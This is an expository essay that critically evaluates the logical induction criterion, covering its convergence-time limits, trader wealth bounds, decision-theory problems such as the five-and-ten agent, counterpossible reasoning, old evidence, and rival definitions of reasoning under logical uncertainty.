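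Calibration can fail for just as long. A reasoner with the right probabilities can look badly calibrated when many claims depend on the same unknown digit, but a logical inductor can also be badly calibrated because its prices are wrong. Suppose that on day $n$ a market prices the claim that the $n$th digit of an unpredictable sequence is a 7. The price is 90 cents for the first trillion days and 10 cents from then on. About a tenth of the claims are true, so the market's average bias over the first trillion days is 80 cents. The average bias converges to zero, as the theorems require, but it is still 40 cents after two trillion days and 0.8 cents after 100 trillion.

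### Running time and waiting time

Garrabrant and colleagues say in their introduction that the properties of their algorithm hold in the limit or asymptotically "with poor convergence bounds", and they call the algorithm impractical. It is impractical because it finds prices by brute-force search, and for each list of prices it tries, it has to check every assignment of true and false to the sentences the pool trades. With 30 sentences there are more than a billion assignments per list, and each extra sentence doubles the number.

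The other problem is knowing how long to wait, and a faster computer would not solve it. A comment under *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* points out that no program can calculate, for every sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of its limit. Suppose a program could do this for a logical inductor over PA and a distance of 25 cents. We could then sort sentences as follows.

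1. Calculate the day for the sentence, and run the market until then.
2. If the price is above 50 cents, put the sentence in the first pile. Otherwise, put it in the second.
3. A theorem's limiting price is a dollar, so its price on that day is at least 75 cents and it goes in the first pile.
4. A refutable sentence's limiting price is zero, so its price is at most 25 cents and it goes in the second pile.

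But logicians have proved that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences in this way, if PA is consistent.

The same argument applies to any computable reasoner whose probabilities approach 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence. If we compare only definitions of such reasoners, the lack of a computable bound on the waiting time has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence against the logical induction criterion. But the argument does not apply to the finitely many days on which the criterion allows absurd prices, because a computable market can easily avoid pricing "1+1=2" at zero on day 23, and the criterion could have required it to.

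### From foolish days to a faulty definition

We can turn these consequences into an argument against the definition.

1. An adequate definition of good reasoning excludes plainly bad reasoning.
2. A market that prices every sentence at zero for its first trillion days, including sentences already proved, reasons badly.
3. Some logical inductors do this.
4. Therefore, the criterion is not an adequate definition of good reasoning, and is at most a necessary condition for it.

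The third premise is a theorem, and the second is hard to deny for anyone who has to use the market during those trillion days. Most of the disagreement concerns the first. Someone who wants a definition of reasoning well *in the long run* can accept the foolish market, because it eventually does so. Garrabrant and colleagues can also accept the conclusion, since they claim only that the criterion captures a portion of good reasoning. Anyone who equates good beliefs with beliefs that are difficult to win bets against will find the conclusion harder to accept, because it is extremely easy to win bets against the market's beliefs on day 23.

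Some uses of probability have a deadline. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates with another program if it can prove that the other will cooperate in return. Bounded versions of FairBot search for this proof within a fixed budget and may not find it. The article offers logical induction as one way to assign something like probabilities to statements that are still unproved. But the logical induction criterion doesn't guarantee sensible prices on any particular day, so a program that has to act on day 23 may not have a sensible price to use.

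Even as a necessary condition, the criterion is weak when we apply it to a reasoner with a limited life. An 80-year life has about 29,000 days. Suppose someone wrote down a finite list of probabilities on each of them, however foolish. Some logical inductor begins with exactly those lists, so nothing the person believed violates the criterion. The criterion applies only to methods that could go on forever, and whichever date we pick, whether a method satisfies it depends entirely on what would happen after that date.

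Derived properties that ignore finitely many days cannot help us choose between definitions that differ only in what they allow early on. Suppose one definition admits only markets whose prices are reasonable from the first day, and another also admits markets whose prices are unreasonable for the first trillion days. If the definitions agree about everything after that, each such property holds under both or neither. These properties therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two definitions, however many there are and however independent they are.

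### Reichenbach's rule and its rivals

Hans Reichenbach faced a similar difficulty in the 1930s, when he tried to justify induction. He considered an endless series of events, such as tosses of a bent coin, and a person who always uses the share of heads observed so far as an estimate of the long-run share. If the share approaches a limit, the estimates will eventually come within any chosen margin of it and stay there. If there is no limit, no method could find one. Reichenbach concluded that the person loses nothing by using this rule.

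The standard objection is that infinitely many other rules come with the same guarantee. If $f_n$ is the share of heads after $n$ tosses, then

$$\text{estimate}_n=f_n+c_n$$

has the same limit as $f_n$ for any numbers $c_n$ that shrink to zero. Suppose 60 percent of tosses have come up heads and $c_n=300/n$. After 1,000 tosses, Reichenbach's rule gives an estimate of 60 percent and the rival gives 90 percent. After a million tosses, the rival gives 60.03 percent. By choosing other values for $c_n$, someone can justify any estimate at all after 1,000 tosses. Reichenbach knew about these rivals and preferred his own rule because it was simpler, which is no reason to think that its estimates are better at any particular time.

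The logical induction criterion has the same weakness, but it excludes more of the markets that converge slowly. Consider a market that prices an already proved sentence at $1-1/n$ dollars on day $n$. This market would pass a test of limits alone, because the price approaches a dollar, but a trader can buy $n$ shares on day $n$ and make a dollar every day without risk. The criterion requires the trader's profit to be finite, so it excludes this market. An efficient trader can even write down an order for $2^n$ shares, so for a proved sentence $\phi$ the sum of $2^n(1-\mathbb{P}_n(\phi))$ over all days after the proof must be finite. The gap between the price and a dollar must therefore eventually shrink faster than $2^{-n}$, but the criterion puts no bound on when this begins.

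Wesley Salmon tried to rescue Reichenbach's argument by adding conditions that apply at every finite time. For example, the estimates for outcomes that exclude each other and cover every case must sum to 1. This rules out adding 30 points to both heads and tails, but not adding 30 to heads and taking 30 from tails. Someone could add a similar clause to the logical induction criterion, such as requiring a price of a dollar for every sentence already proved. The clause would rule out the ruined day 23 but still allow a market to price every unproved theorem at zero for a trillion days.

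### The dispute over rates

*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* links to an essay that objects to the definition of exploitation along these lines. The essay's author defends it in the comments as IAFF User 240. The main complaint is that the definition depends on whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, but not on how quickly the market stops the trader from profiting. This is slightly exaggerated, because the example of $2^n$ shares shows that the criterion does restrict how fast some prices converge. But the complaint is right that the criterion doesn't limit how late good behaviour can start.

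Another complaint is that the results are *pointwise*. For each efficiently computable sequence of theorems, the market prices them well after some day, but there may be no single day that works for all such sequences. In the published algorithm, only finitely many traders have joined the pool by any given day, so most of the patterns that the market will eventually learn have not yet affected its prices.

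The critic compares two ways of finding where a smooth curve crosses zero. Newton's method uses the slope of the curve to improve each guess. The other method tries all the fractions in an arbitrary order and eventually comes as close to the answer as anyone likes. Both methods satisfy a definition that requires only eventual success, but only Newton's method is useful.

The critic also imagines a version of the algorithm that stops admitting traders after an astronomically large number. Its output would be identical to the original's for longer than anyone will live, but the proofs that it satisfies the criterion would no longer work. This example shows that a market can match the published algorithm for a trillion days and still fail the criterion, while the ruined market shows that one can satisfy it despite being useless for that long.

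One reply is that definitions in terms of limits are normal. In complexity theory, a problem with a polynomial-time algorithm still has one after someone changes the answers to finitely many inputs, since a program can store the changed answers in a list. In statistics, an estimator is *consistent* if its estimates converge to the truth. An estimator that returns 17 until it has a million observations and then uses their average is consistent whenever the average is. Limit definitions can therefore be useful, but statisticians don't treat consistency as the definition of a good estimator. They also ask how large the errors are for a given number of observations.

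Another commenter replies that it would be unreasonable to demand one day after which no trader can make much money. Three consecutive digits of pi that are too far out to calculate have 1,000 possible values, and a reasoner with no information about them would price each value at a tenth of a cent. A trader whose program happens to contain the right value can turn one dollar into 1,000. There will always be new digits and new traders with the answers built in, so the market's failure to stop them all in advance is not a fault. The commenter adds that a single efficient trader can enforce many patterns at once, so pointwise results are stronger than they sound.

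IAFF User 240 accepts that uniform results are hard to get but regards this as "a failure of the framework", since the researchers chose to define good beliefs by reference to efficient traders. Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had called for a weaker Dutch book test, but that did not commit anyone to this version. The critic is also not sure that the criterion is a necessary condition, since a fast reasoner might have to risk some of the failures it forbids in order to do well at finite times.

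### What the algorithm guarantees beyond the criterion

The published algorithm has some finite guarantees that the criterion does not require. Two commenters observe that one can bound each trader's total winnings, much as learning theorists bound the number of mistakes a method makes without saying when it will make them.

The limit follows from how the algorithm combines its traders. The pool as a whole always gains less than a dollar. Trader number $k$, when held to a maximum loss of $b$ dollars, has a weight of $2^{-k-b}$ in the pool. All the other members together can lose at most

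$$\sum_{j\ge1}\sum_{c\ge1}2^{-j-c}\,c=2$$

dollars. So if the trader's net gain is $G$, then $2^{-k-b}G$ must be less than 3, and

$$G<3\cdot2^{k+b}.$$

This holds on every day and in every plausible world. If the trader that buys underpriced theorems is number 20 on the list and never risks more than a dollar, it can make at most about 6.3 million dollars. If it makes at least 10 cents per theorem, it can profit from fewer than 63 million of them. If it is number 1,000, the limit on its winnings has 302 digits.

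The bound depends heavily on the order of the list, which is arbitrary in the published algorithm. The commenters suggest giving each trader a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, so that simple strategies count for more. Even then, a trader with a 100-bit program and a one-dollar limit could win up to about $7.6\times10^{30}$ dollars. The critic agrees that a good ordering might lead to good algorithms but denies that this would be evidence for the criterion, because algorithms with terrible orderings satisfy it too.

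A limit on the number of mistakes also doesn't determine when the last one happens. The trader that waits for its last purchase to be proved before buying again may not make its fifth purchase until day 65,536, and the market can misprice every theorem in between without adding to the trader's winnings. But the limit does give some information about finite times. A trader that buys a sentence below 40 cents and sells it above 60 makes at least 20 cents each time the price climbs from one level to the other, so a limit on its winnings also limits the number of climbs. If there can be at most 100 climbs, at least one of any 101 separate stretches of days contains no complete climb.

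This kind of guarantee, called *metastability*, ensures a calm stretch of any chosen length before a calculable date, although another climb may follow. *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) derives such guarantees, and in some cases full rates of convergence, from theorems about random processes that originally showed only convergence. Its results don't cover logical inductors, but the example of the climbs suggests similar methods could work for the published algorithm. They could not work for logical inductors in general, because one can always add more climbs to a finite stretch of prices.

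### Standards that apply on a given day

Recent work on related problems gives finite bounds a larger role. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies an ideal predictor that can consult an oracle, which supplies answers no ordinary program could. The predictor's loss at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The article proves that the predictor's total expected loss exceeds a suitable rival's by at most a constant, however long the two run. A market could meet such a standard only if its early errors were limited too, although the constant may be large and the errors may come late.

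*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a score that applies at a single moment, for use in testing and training language models. The score is the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by trading at most one share in total across a finite set of propositions whose logical relations are known. Suppose a model gives both a sentence and its negation a probability of 60 percent. A bettor can sell half a share of each for 60 cents in total and will owe exactly 50 cents, so the score is 10 cents. A market that prices "1+1=2" at zero immediately gets the worst possible score, one dollar. The article also considers restricted classes of bettor, as Garrabrant and colleagues do.

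A score of this kind excludes the ruined day 23, but it measures only guaranteed profits. Prices of 98, 1 and 1 cents for three equally common outcomes get a perfect score of zero, because no bettor can guarantee a profit from a single round of bets. The logical induction criterion rules out such prices by letting traders bet on the pattern repeatedly, with no limit on how long they take to profit. A finite-time version would have to specify how many repetitions a reasoner is allowed before failing to notice the pattern counts as a fault.

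## Missing consequences

Even a market with sensible prices from the first day could lack something people want from a good reasoner. Besides Gaifman inductivity, four of the seventeen desiderata do not follow from the logical induction criterion: efficiency, decision rationality, sensible answers to *counterpossible* questions (about what would follow if a provable claim were false), and credit for old evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss all four as open questions.

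### When a gap counts against a definition

No definition implies every property we might want. The definition of a prime number doesn't help us find large primes, but nobody rejects it for that reason. A missing property counts against a definition only if three conditions hold.

1. *The concept requires the property.* Otherwise a right definition could lack it too.
2. *Some rival definition has it*, without giving up other properties that matter as much. If no rival does, the gap may reflect a limit on all reasoners, as the lack of Gaifman inductivity does among computable reasoners with coherent limits.
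3. *No addition to the definition would supply it.* If some logical inductors have the property, an extra clause can pick them out, and the criterion may still describe part of good reasoning.

### Speed

The criterion limits the traders' computing time but not the market's. Someone might find a faster algorithm than the published one, but no logical inductor over PA can run in polynomial time. If one did, an efficient trader could run its program, learn the price of each liar sentence in advance and bet on the profitable side, just as a trader with unlimited time could against any computable market.

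We can slow a logical inductor down so that on day $n$ it shows the latest prices its program can compute in $n$ steps, but the resulting market no longer satisfies the logical induction criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm with Solomonoff's ideal predictor. No computer can run that predictor, but its basic method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. They suggest a similar experiment for logic, which would take a narrow domain and a set of very fast traders, use a standard approximation method to find roughly stable prices, and check whether the program learns to follow logical patterns.

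Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that models nobody could run are worth studying because they can explain something that also matters for practical models. But they add that what makes a model impractical sometimes also makes it too unlike the thing it should explain. This warning applies to logical inductors because the market needs more computing time than any trader who bets against it, whereas people have to form beliefs even when others can calculate faster.

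The lack of speed is harmless if the criterion should describe only long-run belief. Reasoning with limited computing power requires speed, however, and no extra clause in the criterion could make a logical inductor run in polynomial time. But no rival has been shown to combine speed with the same long-run properties. The 2015 algorithm that passes the Benford test runs within a time limit, but the paper that introduced it left open whether its probabilities even converge on undecidable sentences.

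### Choosing what to think about

Leonard Savage asked in 1967 for an extension of probability theory that would account for the effort of thinking. A reasoner who needs to know about Goldbach's conjecture by Friday should work on sentences that might imply or refute it, and stop once the right decision is clear. Garrabrant and colleagues see no obvious way to make their algorithm do this. It looks for prices at which the whole pool of traders can gain almost nothing, so it has to price every sentence the pool trades, including those no one needs to know about.

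They suggest that a separate algorithm could direct the work. It would use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which other facts probably bear on Goldbach's conjecture, and would sometimes train the inductor further when that seemed the best use of computing time. They call these ideas "purely speculative".

This gap is only weak evidence against the definition. A mathematician who chooses problems badly can still have well-judged beliefs about them, so good belief may not require choosing problems well. Researchers on *metareasoning*, such as Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, have studied algorithms that choose what to compute next. The criterion doesn't forbid combining such an algorithm with a logical inductor, though nobody has shown that the combination would work well.

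### Five dollars or ten

An agent can make bad decisions with a logical inductor even if it has all the time it needs. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, considers an agent that chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill each day. The agent uses the market's prices to calculate the expected payoff conditional on each action, then takes the five if its expected payoff is higher and the ten otherwise. With some logical inductors, the agent ends up taking the five instead of learning to take the ten.

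Suppose the market has the following prices one morning.

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the five | 99 cents |
| The agent takes the five and receives five dollars | 99 cents |
| The agent takes the ten | 1 cent |
| The agent takes the ten and receives ten dollars | 0.01 cents |

The agent is certain to receive five dollars conditional on taking the five, but has only a 1 percent chance of receiving ten dollars conditional on taking the ten. If it would otherwise receive nothing, the expected payoff of taking the ten is 10 cents, so it takes the five.

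A trader with a better estimate can bet on the conditional claim by buying one share of the last sentence for 0.01 cents and selling a hundredth of a share of "the agent takes the ten" for the same amount.

| What the agent does | Trader's gain |
|---|---|
| Takes the five | 0 |
| Takes the ten and receives ten dollars | 99 cents |
| Takes the ten and receives nothing | −1 cent |

The agent takes the five, so the trader breaks even. Until the deductive process outputs the agent's choice, the trader is 99 cents ahead in some plausible worlds, but that output rules out those worlds. The same thing happens every day, and the trader's gains never accumulate.

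Garrabrant's proof uses a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to keep the conditional prices where they are. Its bets about taking the five are accurate and its bets about taking the ten never take effect, so it loses nothing and can place the same bets the next day. The other traders are too poor to move the prices much.

Affine coherence doesn't prevent this because it constrains differences between prices, whereas a conditional probability is a ratio. As the market learns that the agent always takes the five, both prices for taking the ten shrink towards zero, so the difference between them vanishes even if one remains a hundred times the other. Closure under conditioning doesn't help either, because it applies to conditions consistent with the axioms, and the axioms refute "the agent takes the ten" on each of these days.

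Agents that rely on proofs can make the same mistake. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that takes the five if it finds a proof of this claim: "If I take the five, I receive five dollars, and if I take the ten, I receive nothing." If the claim has a proof, the agent will find it and take the five. The second half of the claim is then true only because the agent doesn't take the ten. The axioms can therefore prove that if the claim is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove the claim itself. Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

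### What exploration repairs and what it costs

The usual repair is to make the agent try each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, the agent takes any action whose market probability is below some small $\varepsilon$. If there is no such action, it compares expected payoffs. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent and the agent still prefers the five. "The agent takes the ten" is then true exactly if that sentence costs less than 1 cent, which makes it a liar sentence. By paradox resistance, its price approaches 1 cent, and no efficient continuous test can reliably pick out the days on which it will be true.

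On those days, the bet on taking the ten finally takes effect. A trader who bets that taking the ten pays ten dollars makes money repeatedly, until the market's conditional price is roughly right. The agent then prefers the ten and takes it on all but about 1 percent of days. It gives up five dollars each time it explores, which averages about 5 cents a day.

Exploration does much more harm when some action is disastrous, since an agent that makes 1,000 decisions will take that action about ten times. An agent still needs to explore even if it is unsure what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always turns left because it believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray hit its circuits, and that it would then be insane. The agent gives turning right a positive probability, but its belief about what would follow is still absurd.

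An action taken at random may also have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Simplifying another of Garrabrant's examples, suppose the agent receives its bill plus 100 dollars times the market's probability that it will take the five. An agent that nearly always takes the five receives about 104 dollars a day, and one that nearly always takes the ten receives about 11. But the market sets its prices before the agent explores, so on any given day taking the ten brings five dollars more than taking the five would have. The agent therefore learns to take the ten and misses most of the money. This is a form of Newcomb's problem, and some decision theorists would say that the agent is right, because its choice can't change a prediction already made.

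Demski and Garrabrant give an example that makes the agent's mistake easier to see. Someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. The interviewer might not punish a single random theft, because they could neither predict it nor see much point in punishing an anomaly. But an applicant who concluded from this that stealing is worthwhile, and made a habit of it, would not get the job.

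In the replies to Garrabrant's post, William_S asked whether extra traders could instead force the market to give every action some minimum probability. Sam Eisenstat answered that this would not make the misleading trader lose money, because its conditional bets take effect only if the agent actually takes the action, whatever probability the market gives it. Eisenstat also observed that the simple game can be repaired without exploration if the market respects the logical connectives exactly and gives probability 1 to everything already proved. Once the market has the proof that taking the ten pays ten dollars, it must give "the agent takes the ten" and "the agent takes the ten and receives ten dollars" the same price, so the conditional price is right. This repair does not extend to games whose payoffs the agent can't prove in time and has to learn from experience.

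Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns information that an agent is better off not acting on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on each high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half, and she loses 25 cents. She should therefore commit to hiding her card before she looks at it, although she will be tempted to show it if it is low.

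In *updateless decision theory*, an agent handles such cases by using its initial probabilities to choose a whole policy before it learns anything. A logical inductor's beliefs also change as it computes, and Garrabrant reports that nobody knows how an agent with such beliefs can go back to reasoning from an earlier point of view.

The belief that taking the ten would pay almost nothing is bad by any ordinary standard, even though the market correctly prices every bet it can settle. Someone who wants the criterion to describe only belief could cite those correct prices and blame the agent for these failures, but the agent needs a better belief in order to choose. Exploration supplies one in the simple game, though exploring has a drawback. A later criterion, *bounded inductive rationality*, applies directly to an agent's choices and payoffs instead of its market prices.

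### Reasoning from a false supposition

The agent's program determines what it will do, so supposing that it does something else contradicts the axioms. A choice between two bills can therefore raise a counterpossible question, which asks what would be true if something impossible were true. Mathematicians often answer such questions. In 1993, they would have said that if Fermat's last theorem were false, some elliptic curves would not be modular. The theorem now has a proof, so in ordinary logic everything follows from its negation, including 1=2, but the 1993 answer still seems better.

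Garrabrant and colleagues see some reason to expect good answers from a logical inductor. Until the theorem is proved, it is false in some plausible worlds, and if the proof takes a long time, the market's beliefs about those worlds are probably reasonable. But they can't prove this, because the price of the theorem's negation converges to zero. Suppose the negation costs 0.001 cents on some day. If "the theorem is false and there is a non-modular elliptic curve" costs 0.0009 cents, the market gives the mathematicians' answer a conditional probability of 90 percent. If the conjunction costs 0.0001 cents, the probability is only 10 percent. These two prices differ by less than a thousandth of a cent, and the theorems about logical inductors don't determine which one the conjunction will have that day.

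The case for requiring this property is fairly strong, since mathematicians reason this way whenever they explore a conjecture by supposing it false. But no rival definition clearly has it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) discusses agents that must suppose their own program outputs something it does not, and says it is unclear whether any satisfactory method of reasoning about such suppositions exists. The gap seriously limits anyone who wants to build an agent from a logical inductor, but so far it is weak evidence that some other definition of good belief is right.

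### Evidence that everyone already had

Mercury's orbit supported general relativity in 1915, although astronomers had known about the drift for decades. Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesian reasoning can't account for this. If a reasoner is already certain of the evidence $e$, then $P(e)=1$ and $P(e\mid T)=1$ for any theory $T$ with a positive probability, and so

$$P(T\mid e)=\frac{P(T)\,P(e\mid T)}{P(e)}=P(T).$$

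The evidence leaves the probability of the theory where it was.

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, separates two questions. The first is why we still call the drift good evidence today, when it no longer raises anyone's confidence. Perhaps we mean only that it would raise our confidence if we had not known about it. The second is what raised Einstein's confidence. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned his theory implied the drift. A logically omniscient reasoner could never learn this, because it would know all of a theory's implications from the start.

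Garber therefore allows uncertainty about implications. He treats "$h$ entails $e$" as an atom without inner structure, much as a bare equation is an atom in a plausible world. He requires only that anyone certain of both $h$ and "$h$ entails $e$" is also certain of $e$, and proves that the laws of probability then allow such claims to have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose $h$ has probability 0.2, "$h$ entails $e$" has probability 0.3, and both together have probability 0.12. Learning the implication raises the probability of $h$ from 0.2 to 0.12/0.3 = 0.4, even if the reasoner was already certain of $e$.

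These rules permit the increase but do not require it. If $h$ and the implication together had a probability of 0.06, learning the implication would leave $h$ at 0.2. Richard Jeffrey also speculated in 1983 that solving the problem of logical omniscience would help with old evidence. More recent proposals by Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson and by Jan Sprenger replace "entails" with a weaker notion of explanation, but *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that these proposals are either unsound or under-motivated. *The Value Provided by a Scientific Explanation* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2022) responds to Glymour by analysing how an explanation adds value to a theory that a mere prediction does not.

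A logical inductor has the uncertainty that Garber needs without any special treatment of implications. Before the proof arrives, "this theory implies the drift" can cost 30 cents, and the theory's price conditional on that sentence can be higher than its current price. But the criterion doesn't guarantee that it will be higher, and it doesn't directly reward traders for explaining the past. Once a fact costs a dollar, nobody can profit by betting on it, so a trader who joins the pool on day 1,000 earns nothing for facts it would have predicted on day 500. A trader can instead bet in advance that theories produced by some specified method will predict well. The method can be one that selects theories for how well they explain old facts, and the trader profits if it succeeds.

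Garrabrant and colleagues claim to solve the problem of old evidence only in a weak sense, because logical inductors get better over time at finding patterns in what they have already seen. A strong solution would also explain how to invent a theory like Einstein's, whereas their algorithm runs through every efficient method for detecting patterns. Good reasoning plausibly requires some credit for old evidence, and the logical induction criterion only permits it. But Garber's account also only permits it, and a further clause might guarantee it. The gap therefore gives little reason to prefer another definition.

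The argument from derived properties depends on an update of this kind. People had wanted calibration for centuries, so its desirability was old evidence by 2016, when they learned that the logical induction criterion implies it. If $h$ is the claim that the criterion is right and $e$ is the judgement that a good reasoner is calibrated, Garber's account explains how a theorem could raise the probability of $h$. He makes much the same exception as Worrall for a hypothesis built specifically to account for a known fact, so computability and inexploitability, the algorithm's two design goals, don't count as evidence for the criterion.

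## Whether the properties single out this criterion

A derived property is evidence that a definition is right only if rival definitions would probably lack it. The logical induction criterion has rivals, so it matters how many of its derived properties are unique to it. It also matters how much those properties constrain a reasoner's beliefs, because many different markets satisfy the criterion.

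### How far logical inductors can disagree

Garrabrant and colleagues begin by asking how much Zhang's bound on prime gaps should raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture. The criterion does not answer this question. It allows any prices on any finite set of days, so on the day the bound appears, one logical inductor may raise its price for the conjecture by 1 cent and another by 40 cents. If PA proves or disproves the conjecture, their prices will converge, but only because both approach the same certainty.

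| Sentence | Do all logical inductors over PA agree on its price? |
|---|---|
| A theorem or a refutable sentence | Yes, in the limit |
| The $n$th member of an efficiently computable sequence of theorems | Yes, on day $n$, up to a difference that shrinks to zero |
| The $n$th member of a sequence that looks random to every market | Yes, in the same sense |
| Any sentence on one particular day | No |
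| A liar sentence about one market's prices | No |
| An undecidable sentence | No, not even in the limit |

Logical inductors can differ almost totally on undecidable sentences. If PA is consistent, then for any rational number strictly between 0 and 1, some logical inductor's price for "PA is consistent" converges to that number. To get a limit of 90 cents, we can add one trader to the pool in the published algorithm. It buys when the price is below 90 cents and sells when it is above, and the number of shares it trades equals the gap in dollars. At a price of 60 cents, it buys 0.3 of a share for 18 cents. It gains 12 cents in worlds where PA is consistent and loses 18 cents in the others. Weighted 90 to 10, these outcomes average a gain of 9 cents, which is the square of the gap when both are in dollars (0.3² = 0.09).

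The algorithm keeps the whole pool's gain below a dollar, and the other traders can lose at most two dollars, so the new trader always gains less than three. The squares of the daily gaps must therefore add up to less than 3, so the price approaches 90 cents. The new trader can't lose more than 27 dollars, since a larger loss in one kind of world would make its weighted average gain negative. Its losses are too small to let any other trader exploit the market, so the market is still a logical inductor. The same method can fix the limits for any finite list of exclusive and exhaustive cases that the axioms leave open, as long as every case gets a positive rational probability.

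Logical inductors have less freedom in the probabilities they assign to infinitely many sentences at once. Suppose a complete list of truth values is so complicated that no program can approximate it, even if it can revise each entry finitely many times. No logical inductor can give that list a positive probability in the limit, because a program could then use the market's prices to approximate it. Every logical inductor must also dominate the universal semimeasure, but two markets can both do so and still disagree. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) reports a similar result, that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are data sequences on which their predictions never converge to each other.

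The average of two logical inductors may fail the criterion. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* shows this with an example that answers a question from Sam Eisenstat. The example uses one logical inductor and, for each day $n$, a liar sentence that is true exactly if this inductor prices it below 50 cents on day $n$. The inductor's prices for these sentences approach 50 cents. A second logical inductor gives its traders enough time to run the first inductor's program, so its prices approach a dollar for the true liar sentences and zero for the false ones. The average of the two inductors therefore prices the true sentences at about 75 cents and the false ones at about 25. A trader can buy the sentences priced near 75 cents and sell those priced near 25, making about 25 cents per share.

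The averaged market still has coherent limits and satisfies provability induction, meaning that its prices for theorems approach 1 in good time, because both of the markets being averaged do. But it is badly calibrated, since all the liar sentences that it prices at about 75 cents are true. Calibration therefore helps distinguish logical inductors from their averages, while provability induction doesn't. A comment under *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* adds that the limits can't form a convex set either. There are only countably many logical inductors, because each is computed by a program, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages.

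None of this shows that the criterion is wrong. Two competent mathematicians can disagree about a conjecture, and most people who accept the laws of probability allow different starting opinions. But the derived properties establish only that the probability assigned to the consistency of PA should lie between 0 and 1.

### Changing the traders

Some alternatives to the criterion differ from it only in which traders they allow. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest changing the traders' time limit, using simpler or richer formulas for their orders, or letting them consult an oracle for the prices. They also consider traders that see no prices, only random verdicts on sentences, drawn with the market's own probabilities. The market would then have to avoid exploitation almost surely.

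*Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* calls the choice of polynomial time "rather arbitrary" and shows how closely some of the alternatives are related. Suppose a new market has on day $n$ the prices that an ordinary logical inductor had on day $2^{2^n}$, so that day 3 of the new market is day 256 of the old one. If the deductive process skips the same days, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the new market.

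Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit the new market, whose $n$th day is day $2^{2^n}$ of the original. An ordinary polynomial-time trader could then place the same orders in the original market on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and stay idle on the other days. It would have enough time because, for large $n$, a polynomial limit on day $2^{2^n}$ allows more steps than the exponential-time trader needs for its $n$th order. The ordinary trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible. The converse can fail because prices on the skipped days may never settle down, even if no exponential-time trader can exploit the prices on the selected days.

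This result makes the polynomial limit look more like a choice of how much thinking counts as a day than a claim about good reasoning. It also weakens the possible objection that a slightly different limit might have led to a completely different theory. But it means that "by day $n$" has no fixed meaning across the family. A belief that is timely under one choice can be very late under another, and the theorems about timely belief don't determine which choice a good reasoner should make.

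### Rivals that do not start from traders

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts from computational complexity. A reasoner without enough computing power to solve a problem exactly is uncertain of the answer, so it makes sense to ask for the answer's expected value. Kosoy formalizes this using average-case complexity, which studies how hard problems are on typical inputs instead of the worst ones. The resulting estimators have many parallels with ordinary probability theory, although their definition involves no market or bettor. Probability-like behavior is therefore poor evidence for a definition based on betting in particular.

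Kosoy also developed a forecasting method in 2017 for *incomplete models*, which describe only some features of the data. A model might specify every second bit of a sequence and leave the rest open. If the true source of the data fits a model on the method's list, the method's forecasts come to fit that model too. Logical inductors have a similar strength, since a trader can profit from one pattern without predicting anything else.

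Another approach assigns probabilities to all sentences and at first ignores whether they can be computed. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) want a language that can express scientific hypotheses, which should include arithmetic, and probabilities that are in some sense accessible to people. They show that several natural proposals produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define, and that therefore no program can compute. The most natural way to weaken these proposals gives probabilities that are definable but still not computable. Similarly, arithmetic can define the limiting prices of a logical inductor as the limits of a computable sequence, but no program can compute them, because they separate the theorems of PA from its refutable sentences. The prices on each day are computable, and the criterion gets its computability from them.

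The universal semimeasure does badly on logic because it assigns zero probability to the complete extensions of PA. Universal inductors avoid this problem. *What are universal inductors again* explains that they are logical inductors over strings of bits. To reason about a theory, one matches the bits to its sentences and conditions on the bits for the theorems already proved. The same universal inductor can be used for PA or ZFC. This approach keeps Solomonoff's goal but relies on the logical induction criterion to reach it, so it supports that criterion more than it supports a rival.

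A predictor doesn't need traders to behave well on sentences about itself either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) constructs a predictor that consults an oracle about its own predictions. The oracle's answers must match what the predictor will compute from them, so the proof involves finding a fixed point in a space of oracles and predictors.

| Approach | What it assigns | Computation | Logical consistency | Where the values have to be right |
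|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductors | Prices to all sentences | Any finite time each day | In the limit, and roughly before then | Sentence $n$ on day $n$ |
| The 2015 algorithm for the Benford test | Probabilities to sentences | Within a time limit | Left open for undecidable sentences | Sequences that look random |
| Hutter and others, 2013 | Probabilities to sentences | No computable approximation | Complete | All decidable sentences from the start |
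| Universal semimeasure, given the axioms | Weights to strings of truth values | Not computable | May break down as the axioms' probability shrinks | Strings that a program can print |
| Optimal polynomial-time estimators | Expected values to answers | Polynomial time | Many parallels with probability theory | Typical inputs |

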